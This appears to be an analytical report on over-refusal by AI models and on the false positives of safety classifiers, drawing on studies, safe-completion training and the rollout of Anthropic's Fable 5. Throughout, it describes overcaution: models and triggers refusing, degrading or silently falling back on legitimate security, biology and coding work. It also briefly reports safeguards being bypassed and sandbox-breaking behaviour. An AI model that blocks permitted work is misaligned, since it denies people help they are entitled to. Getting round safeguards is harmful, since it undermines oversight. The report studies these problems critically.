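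The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The totals suggest that each conversation involved only one model, so the models probably faced different requests and their rates are only roughly comparable. All three models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence about refusal training than about current assistants.

The rates varied widely by task:

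| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack-related vocabulary seems to explain part of this. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 words such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The two groups are different requests from different moments in the competition, though Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. Students who wrote "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier things.

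The attack words can't explain most of the refusals, either. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained one, and that those prompts account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. When the team tried to predict refusals from the attack words and any claim of authorisation, the predictions scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from embeddings, which represent a prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The models were probably reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones. This is hardly better for defenders than a word list, because requests to study an attack resemble requests to plan one.

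The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses once may answer the same prompt on a second try. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, was for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but the other figures imply that there were only about ten of these. Even so, the results support the suspicion that a penetration tester can make a refusal more likely by describing the job accurately.

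The team's method of counting refusals adds more uncertainty. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain either of the last two, so the figure for malware analysis is especially doubtful. Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, but the paper's count also includes deflections and vague answers.

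Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. They marked 35% as refusals, while the program had marked 50%, so they called their published rates upper bounds. That doesn't quite follow, because the sample evidently contained a much higher share of detected refusals than the full set did. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the answers, which implies 35 false detections and 5 missed refusals. If the same error rates applied to all 2,390 conversations, about 100 false detections would cancel out about 100 missed refusals, so the overall 12.2% could be about right even if many of the individual labels are wrong.

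### Two ways to ask about fireworks

OpenAI introduced its alternative, safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts that both ask for the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first sounds like an engineering exercise, while the second starts by asking how to light the charge and sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that someone who asks about igniting fireworks could be preparing a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives.

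OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, answered the first prompt in full, with a list of components, and refused the second in one sentence. When given the first prompt, GPT-5 declined to provide specifications. It advised the user to follow fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

GPT-5 was thus less helpful than o3 to a professional who used the first wording. A professional who used the second would probably have been better off with GPT-5, although the paper doesn't show GPT-5's answer to that prompt. The example is mainly about a harmful answer that o3 gave, but it also shows that judging the answer can make a model less helpful to legitimate users.

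### How the training works

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. The team adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and has a reasoning model think through the policy and write an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the original prompt, without the policy, paired with the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to apply rules that it can no longer see. The examples teach three kinds of response:

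- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it;
- a refusal with a short reason and safer alternatives, if even a partial answer would break the policy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from scores. Two reward models each read the prompt and the final answer, much as an exchange classifier does. One gives a score for safety, s, and the other a score for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

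r = h × s

An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The safety score s falls with the severity of the violation, and a severe violation reduces s, and therefore the whole reward, to zero.

With invented scores, three answers to a borderline question might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
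|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The general explanation easily earns the highest reward. If the question were harmless, the full instructions should score 1.0 for safety and earn the highest reward instead. But if the safety model mistakenly gave them 0.5, their reward would be 0.50, and the model would learn to give the general explanation. Because of a false positive by the reward model, the model can therefore keep holding back long after the reward model has stopped running. The user gets a vaguer answer than the question deserved, without any block or warning.

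OpenAI also changed the policy the model learns. For wrongdoing, the test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. It is now whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate harm, for example through detailed procedures or troubleshooting. The model can therefore give a broad overview of car thieves' methods. Intent still matters, but only when a user states a clear wish to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

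### GPT-5 against o3, and a controlled experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and marked each answer safe or unsafe. It then rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal or something irrelevant) to 4 (a full answer).

The team compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. These models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the team also trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and varied only the safety training. The table shows the safe-completion version's results relative to those of the refusal-trained version.

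| Apparent intent | GPT-5 vs o3: safety | GPT-5 vs o3: helpfulness | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Higher | Higher | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | 9 points higher | Higher | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | 10 points higher | Much higher | About the same | More than 1 point higher |

In the controlled experiment, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer, but some of GPT-5's improvement over o3 on malicious prompts probably had other causes. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the experiment's safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart.

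Helpfulness improves modestly for legitimate users and much more on malicious prompts, where a model can gain a point on the scale just by replacing "I can't help with that" with some safety advice. Some of the gain on malicious prompts may still benefit legitimate users, because the model that sorted the prompts was cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use ones malicious.

The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe answers. When o3 gives a pyrotechnician a complete answer and the grader marks it unsafe, the answer lowers o3's safety score but isn't counted in its helpfulness average. The two models' averages therefore cover different sets of answers, and the most complete answers to dual-use questions are the most likely to be missing.

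People who judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy mostly agreed with the automatic grading. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated GPT-5's answers safe 90% of the time and o3's 85%. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, and rated the rest as ties. In the controlled experiment, they rated the safe-completion model's answers safe 90% of the time and the comparison model's 87%, and found the safe-completion model more helpful by 53% to 30%.

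The remaining failures were also milder. The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe was 50% lower for GPT-5 than for o3, and 33% lower in the controlled experiment. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, an automatic grader rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

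### Partial answers that don't count as refusals

An answer scores 3 out of 4 on the helpfulness scale if it partly addresses the request or offers suitable alternatives. A student might give a 3 to a general account of how a virus enters cells, but the same account might be worthless to a virologist, who already knows it and needs the missing detail. OpenAI chose its human reviewers for their record on knowledge work in general, so their preferences aren't conclusive evidence of how specialists would rate answers in their own fields.

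A test that counts only refusals would miss the virologist's problem. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts and recorded partial answers separately from refusals. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for a human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. On the harmless versions, with human proteins, the models refused 20.0% of the time and gave partial or evasive answers another 18.0%, so counting only refusals would miss about half of the problem.

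Gemini 3.1 Pro shows most clearly how a low refusal rate can make a model look more permissive than it is. On the dual-use versions it refused only 17.0% of the time, but it gave a full answer only 16.2% of the time. Most of its answers (64.3%) were partial. Across all the models, though, counting partial answers hardly changes the ranking from most to least restrictive. A company that compared models by refusal rate alone might still choose the same one, but it would misjudge how often its scientists would get full answers.

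GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and 87.7% of the dual-use ones, and gave partial answers to just 6.8% of the dual-use prompts. This is surprising because safe-completions should lead to few refusals and many partial answers if they work in biology as intended. The model also refused about 97% of requests for bioinformatics scripts, which Weidener and colleagues had included as a control because a well-calibrated model should hardly ever refuse them.

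The cause may be a separate filter rather than the model, because the team recorded what each company's service returned after any filtering. OpenAI's biology monitor may have blocked answers that GPT-5.5 would have given. If so, training the model to give partial answers did little for these users, since a stricter trigger then blocked those answers.

### When the model misjudges its own answer

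Safe-completions also depend on the model leaving out the right details. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Each answer gets a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, or 0 if the grader considers it unsafe.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56, compared with an average of 0.42 across all the models. This gives some independent support to OpenAI's method, although GPT-5.4 also wrote the prompts, which may have given it an advantage. When a model stayed safe on both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. By this measure, a user whose question sounds ambiguous gets almost as much help, as long as the model judges the limits correctly.

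The models often misjudged partial answers. The grader found 58% of general, high-level answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Models probably choose general answers for riskier questions, so the comparison doesn't show that generality makes an answer worse. But it does undermine the assumption that leaving out the steps makes an answer safe, because a general answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Only 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe. This is a problem for experts, because the safest kind of partial answer replaces their question with another.

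The wording of a prompt still affected whether the answer was safe. Across different phrasings of the same dual-use prompt, the models gave only safe answers in 53% of sets, only unsafe ones in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. Yuan and colleagues had criticised o3 for a similar sensitivity to wording, but in its decisions to refuse rather than in the safety of its answers. GPT-5.4's safe answers were more consistent in helpfulness than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, varying by 0.08 on average between phrasings, compared with 0.23.

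To find out why the unsafe answers occurred, Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often correctly chose a limited answer or a refusal for requests it had earlier answered with unsafe detail. Recognising a risky request and keeping an answer within limits are evidently separate skills, which is a reason to keep an output trigger even with a model trained this way.

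These results depend heavily on one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its ratings of dual-use answers differed from those of human annotators by 0.78 on average. The annotators, four computer science undergraduates, differed from one another by 0.56. If people disagree by that much about how harmful a partial answer is, a reward model trained to make the same judgement will rate some answers as too harmful and others as not harmful enough.

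### Safe-completions in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI mainly measured how GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests by its share of safe completions with the separate triggers switched off. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the company also reports how often the model refuses legitimate requests. It says that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures and adds fewer needless or judgemental caveats. But unnecessary refusals in OpenAI's biology test roughly doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

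OpenAI has also extended the idea to agents. In its tests of "agentic safe completions", it judges the model's actions as well as its final message. An agent could in principle complete the harmless steps of a task and leave out the harmful one, though a partly finished task may be less useful than a partial explanation.

At the same time, information about the user has become more important again. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's training lets it be more conservative on a wider range of dual-use subjects with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Most other users could then get less cautious answers, because the model doesn't have to treat everyone as a possible attacker. But a toxicologist flagged by mistake could get more guarded answers to questions the model would answer fully for someone else.

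## How broadly to set a trigger: the case of Claude Fable 5

A developer can broaden a trigger by lowering the score at which it fires or by writing rules that cover more subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model's triggers very broad, then spent the next five months narrowing most of them. The case shows how much harmless work a broad trigger can interrupt and what a company may gain by accepting those interruptions.

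### Choosing a threshold within fixed limits

Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by maximising recall within fixed limits on false positives. They set separate limits for ordinary prompts and for harmless ones that sound unsafe, because a threshold can work well on one kind and badly on the other. Here is an invented example with a single threshold:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Borderline prompts flagged |
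|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 1.5% | 20% |

If the developer allows at most 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 5% of borderline ones to be flagged, it chooses a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would catch more attacks and still meet the limit for ordinary prompts, but it would flag too many borderline ones. The developer can't derive these limits from the data, because they depend on how much interruption it is willing to impose.

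Sharma and colleagues put resistance to attacks first in their prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the improved version, which had a refusal rate of 1.74%, they expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied.

Fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against the later version than against the prototype. New thresholds alone should have let more attacks through, so they do not fully explain the drop in refusals, and most of the prototype's refusals probably added little protection. The comparison somewhat favours the later version, because participants had designed their attacks to beat the prototype. The 0.38% increase in refusals comes from a third version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. That narrower scope may account for part of the difference from 1.74%.

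### The safety margin

With Fable 5, Anthropic gave much lower priority to avoiding false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifiers flag because they don't look clearly safe, even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A standard rule from decision theory shows when a wide margin makes sense. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, a false alarm has a cost of a, and letting a harmful request through has a cost of m. Flagging the request is worthwhile if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means that p must exceed

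p* = a / (a + m)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is about 0.1%. The trigger should then flag a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. But nobody can measure m well for a rare catastrophe, and small changes in its assumed value can move many harmless requests across the threshold.

The best trigger also depends on what happens when it fires. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, a less capable Claude model normally answers instead, which Anthropic calls a far better experience than a refusal. If this fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, and m stays the same, p* drops to about 0.01% and the best trigger is broader still. But m also falls, because the weaker model may give some of the same help. If the weaker model can do everything the user asked for just as well, switching models prevents no harm.

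Another reason for the margin, according to Anthropic, is that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary should reach only requests that are probably harmless, because the dangerous ones lie further inside it.

### June: a launch with most of biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's output to train a competing model. Requests they flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

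Biology had the broadest coverage. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) later described the coverage in stronger terms, stating that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries.

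Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the system switched to the weaker model when the writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

Fable 5's classifiers read both requests and outputs, so the case is evidence about how broadly to set a trigger, but not about whether input triggers make more mistakes than output triggers. Reading the answer would hardly have helped with the protein question, because the answer is as much about biology as the question is. The question about bleach and ammonia would probably have fallen back to Opus 4.8 too, but that user would have lost little, since Opus 4.8 can explain first aid well.

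### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said in the announcement that early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Some later accounts changed the meaning of this figure. For example, a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate".

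The 5% is a share of sessions, which can contain many requests, and it includes correct flags as well as mistakes. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. That would still be about five times the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged in its trial on live traffic.

The fallback rate in a particular profession can also differ greatly from the average. Suppose 3% of sessions involved biology and nearly all of them fell back. Biologists would then lose Fable 5 almost every time they used it for work, while the total stayed below 5% and most other users noticed nothing. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK saw a fallback rate significantly above 5% in tests with legitimate security prompts. That can be consistent with the average, which covers all users rather than only those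 who write about security.

### July: more false alarms in ordinary coding

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

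Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

According to Anthropic, the direct gain in safety was small, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. In the formula, m was therefore close to zero for this behaviour. But Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government to resolve the dispute, so it probably accepted the extra false positives partly to make the model available again. The episode also shows that when outsiders treat a bypass that reaches only the safety margin as a serious breach, the company has a reason to defend the margin too,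 which means blocking more harmless work.

Users noticed a change in July, and many developers believed that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). An outside tester then found that the model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

After the return, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block:

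| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
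| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

The list helps separate two kinds of complaint. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO magazine in June that Fable 5 sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post, according to SC Media. SecurityBrief UK's practitioner found that references to CVEs, the standard catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities, often caused a fallback.

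Anthropic lists incident response, security news and questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign. It published the list after these complaints, but the list suggests that most of them describe errors by Anthropic's own standards. A better classifier could fix those errors without a change in policy.

By contrast, Anthropic intends to block penetration testers' requests, even when a client ordered the test and the request is harmless, because an attacker could send the same words. A more accurate classifier would therefore block these testers more reliably. Both kinds of user see a model switch, and neither can easily tell whether the system made a mistake or worked as intended.

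In a statement about access to the models, Anthropic said its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained they were overly broad. But such complaints don't show that safeguards are strong, as Unit 42's comparison of cloud platforms showed. Anthropic's better evidence is that its testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a way to bypass the safeguards broadly.

### August: new rules for biology

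On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. To build it, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and produced new training data from the revised rules. Sharma and colleagues had used the same approach when they expanded their list of permitted topics.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could discuss lab results, symptoms and biology lessons with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

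The 85% reduction is for all fallbacks, so the reduction in mistaken ones was probably larger. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch involved material that Anthropic still wanted to block, and the new classifier flagged all 10. Then 5 of the 15 remaining fallbacks would be mistakes, down 94% from 90. If the traffic in the tests resembled real use, most biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

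Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the recall of either version. The update therefore shows that many interruptions were unnecessary under the new rules, but not whether the narrower trigger catches as much misuse.

Rewriting rules can't fix some of the remaining blocks, because legitimate and harmful research may involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't determine from the science alone why a user wants to isolate those components.

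### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*. Anthropic explained that this was partly because users could now have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so the drop wasn't entirely due to a more accurate classifier.

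Benchmark results from the release also indicate how much the remaining triggers reduce Fable 5.1's performance. Cybersecurity360's *Claude Fable 5.1 e Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to tasks on which Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Paddo says that these tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

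If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they changed a success into a failure on at least 5.1% of the tasks, or about one in 12 of those that Mythos 5.1 solved. They probably fired on more, because the fallback model would have solved some flagged tasks anyway. This doesn't mean that one in 20 ordinary coding requests fails, because the benchmark consists of hard technical tasks. But it shows that a fallback can leave the user without a finished task, even though it looks much milder than a refusal.

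Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing across three products, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If almost all blocks fell into those two categories, these figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

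Together, the two cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity interruptions, and the cuts of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of those in biology. These estimates are rough, because the first cybersecurity cut was measured in false positives and the second in all blocks. They also assume that nothing else changed between the tests. They can't be used to work out the current share of sessions with a fallback, because users and their requests have changed since June, when Anthropic estimated that share at less than 5%.

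Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the company removed more than half of the blocks without losing protection, much as Sharma and colleagues did after their prototype. False positives still occur, however. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff reports a fallback during an independent evaluation, on a request for a plan to harden an application against attacks. That request seems to belong to the benign category in Anthropic's July list.

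Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that Opus 5.5 also has broad biology classifiers, similar to Fable 5's, while the less capable Opus 5 doesn't fall back to another model on biology questions. The same page says that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. Cybersecurity, the remaining category, must therefore have had a higher rate. This may be because ordinary programming overlaps with security work more than everyday health questions do with virology.

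### Was the earlier release worth the interruptions?

Anthropic argues that broad triggers let it release Fable 5 weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise biology classifier. This is plausible, since the narrower classifier arrived 59 days after the launch.

For many users, a fallback is also no worse than a delay. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, a biologist would have had to use Opus 4.8 for everything. After the release, the biologist still got Opus 4.8 for biology but could use Fable 5 for other work, such as writing a grant application or analysing a budget. Early release may also have helped Anthropic find mistakes. The company began keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives.

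The argument is weaker for people whose work crosses the boundary unpredictably. A programmer can choose Opus 4.8 at the start of a task and know what to expect. If Fable 5 plans a large change to a program and a weaker model takes over halfway through, the result may be worse than if either model had done the whole job. The programmer may also spend time finding out which word or file caused the switch. Anthropic's case depends on these losses being small, but its published figures count fallbacks and don't measure the time or work lost.

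The trigger caught "What is protein?", a mistake that Anthropic corrected within days. The quick fix suggests that more testing with simple biology questions could have prevented it without delaying the release. The broader exclusion of virology and toxicology is easier to defend, because Anthropic's own tests had found that Fable 5 could provide significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. An early release can justify temporarily blocking such subjects when harmless and dangerous requests are hard to separate.

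The July change needs a separate defence. Programmers who had used Fable 5 for debugging in June got back a version that was interrupted more easily. This was better for them than the suspension but worse than what they had before it. By Anthropic's account, the behaviour that prompted the change gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

### Verified access for professionals

If harmless and harmful requests contain the same words, a better classifier can't tell them apart, but information about the user can help. Suppose one in 200 requests for a certain kind of penetration test, or 0.5%, comes from an attacker. At a threshold p* of 0.1%, a trigger should flag all of these requests. If verifying users reduces the share of attackers to one in 20,000, or 0.005%, it falls below the same threshold, and the trigger should let the requests through.

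Anthropic has two programmes for this purpose. The Cyber Verification Program accepts organisations and individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations. Applicants can seek access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in their field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company recently expanded both programmes. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue for verified defensive security work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that neither company guarantees approval.

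Access also varies by model. Under Anthropic's current guidance, Opus 5.5 isn't available through the Cyber Verification Program. Organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through the program can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. A security team may therefore have to choose between the newest Opus model and one that interrupts its work less often.

Another approach is to restrict the task. Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed, according to Help Net Security. Because the product limits what users can ask for, Anthropic doesn't need to learn as much about each user.

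Verification works best for people with an employer or a public record of research. A student, a hobbyist or someone repairing an old device may have an equally harmless purpose but much less evidence of it.

### Codex and reverse engineering

In autumn 2026, many such hobbyists were using AI agents for reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program or device works without its source code. Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool that connects to Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had made this much easier. People used it to replace the software on smart TVs and to revive devices that their manufacturers had abandoned.

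By November, some of them were running into safeguards. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Codex users had received warnings or lost some or all access to their accounts. One person who had used Codex on Samsung TVs said OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse". According to Cornelißen, that user denied ever using OpenAI's models to exploit vulnerabilities and said the work was only local reverse engineering.

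Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and resulted from difficult decision boundaries. He said OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that it was fixing the problem. OpenAI's documentation warns that legitimate cybersecurity work, and even unrelated activity, can trigger a safeguard.

The available evidence fits Gogineni's explanation better than Koebler's view that big AI companies are protecting other big companies from customers who want control of their devices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* notes that there is no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking from TVs triggered the restrictions. Taking a device's software apart also looks much like the first stage of searching it for vulnerabilities, so a simpler explanation is that a broad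 cybersecurity trigger fired. Still, the reports come from users who chose to post about their experience, so they can't be used to estimate how often Codex makes this mistake.

Claude Code users had similar trouble, reporting false alarms since September while analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer and reverse engineering an old game. Anthropic's July list had classed malware reverse engineering as benign, but its classifiers also target vulnerability analysis of compiled programs, and the two tasks can begin in the same way. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't rule out security research on systems the user owns, but, as Cornelißen observes, the classifier can't establish from the task who owns the printer.

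The companies differed mainly in how they responded to a flag. A flagged Claude Code request normally went to Opus 4.8, which could continue the analysis, while some Codex users lost access to their accounts. A false alarm does far more harm when it leads to an account ban than to a model switch, so under the formula a ban should have a higher threshold. A ban also calls for better evidence, such as a human review of the account, than a single classifier score.

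Some users have responded by leaving. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told reporters that overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He has used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

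## What the user sees when a trigger fires

After similar false alarms, Claude Code users got a weaker model and some Codex users lost their accounts. The harm depends on whether users find out what happened, whether they can continue, and whether anyone corrects the mistake.

| Response | Does the user learn what happened? | Can they carry on? | Can they contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner beside the answer | Yes | Yes, with the full answer | They can dismiss it |
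| Refusal | Usually, but often not the exact cause | Only by rephrasing or changing model | Through feedback or support |
| Answer cut off midway | Only if the interface marks the break | With a fragment, or by asking again | Through feedback or support |
| Fallback | Yes in Anthropic's apps, not always elsewhere | Yes, with a weaker model | Through feedback |
| Hidden reduction in quality | No | Yes, with a worse answer they may trust | No, because they don't know about it |
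| Account ban | Yes, though perhaps not which message caused it | No | Through a formal appeal |

### Crisis banners

When a conversation on Claude.ai suggests that someone may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, a banner offers helplines and a tool for making a safety plan. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude produces the banner. The user can dismiss it, and it won't appear again for about two hours. Declining the help doesn't affect the user's account.

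Anthropic's trigger is deliberately broad. A classifier scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. The company's written protocol also includes people who want advice on helping someone else. A novelist writing a suicide scene may therefore see a banner she doesn't need. A worried friend may find the banner useful, since helplines also take calls from people concerned about others.

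Anthropic's accounts of the banner don't include error rates. The closest figures are for the model itself. In a test with synthetic requests about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless requests. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when its testers signalled self-harm. This is some evidence of recall, but it doesn't show how often the banner appears unnecessarily.

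A trigger for suicide risk probably produces many false positives, because conversations that involve such risk are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hypothetical trigger with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 475 of every million messages and wrongly flag about 10,000. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

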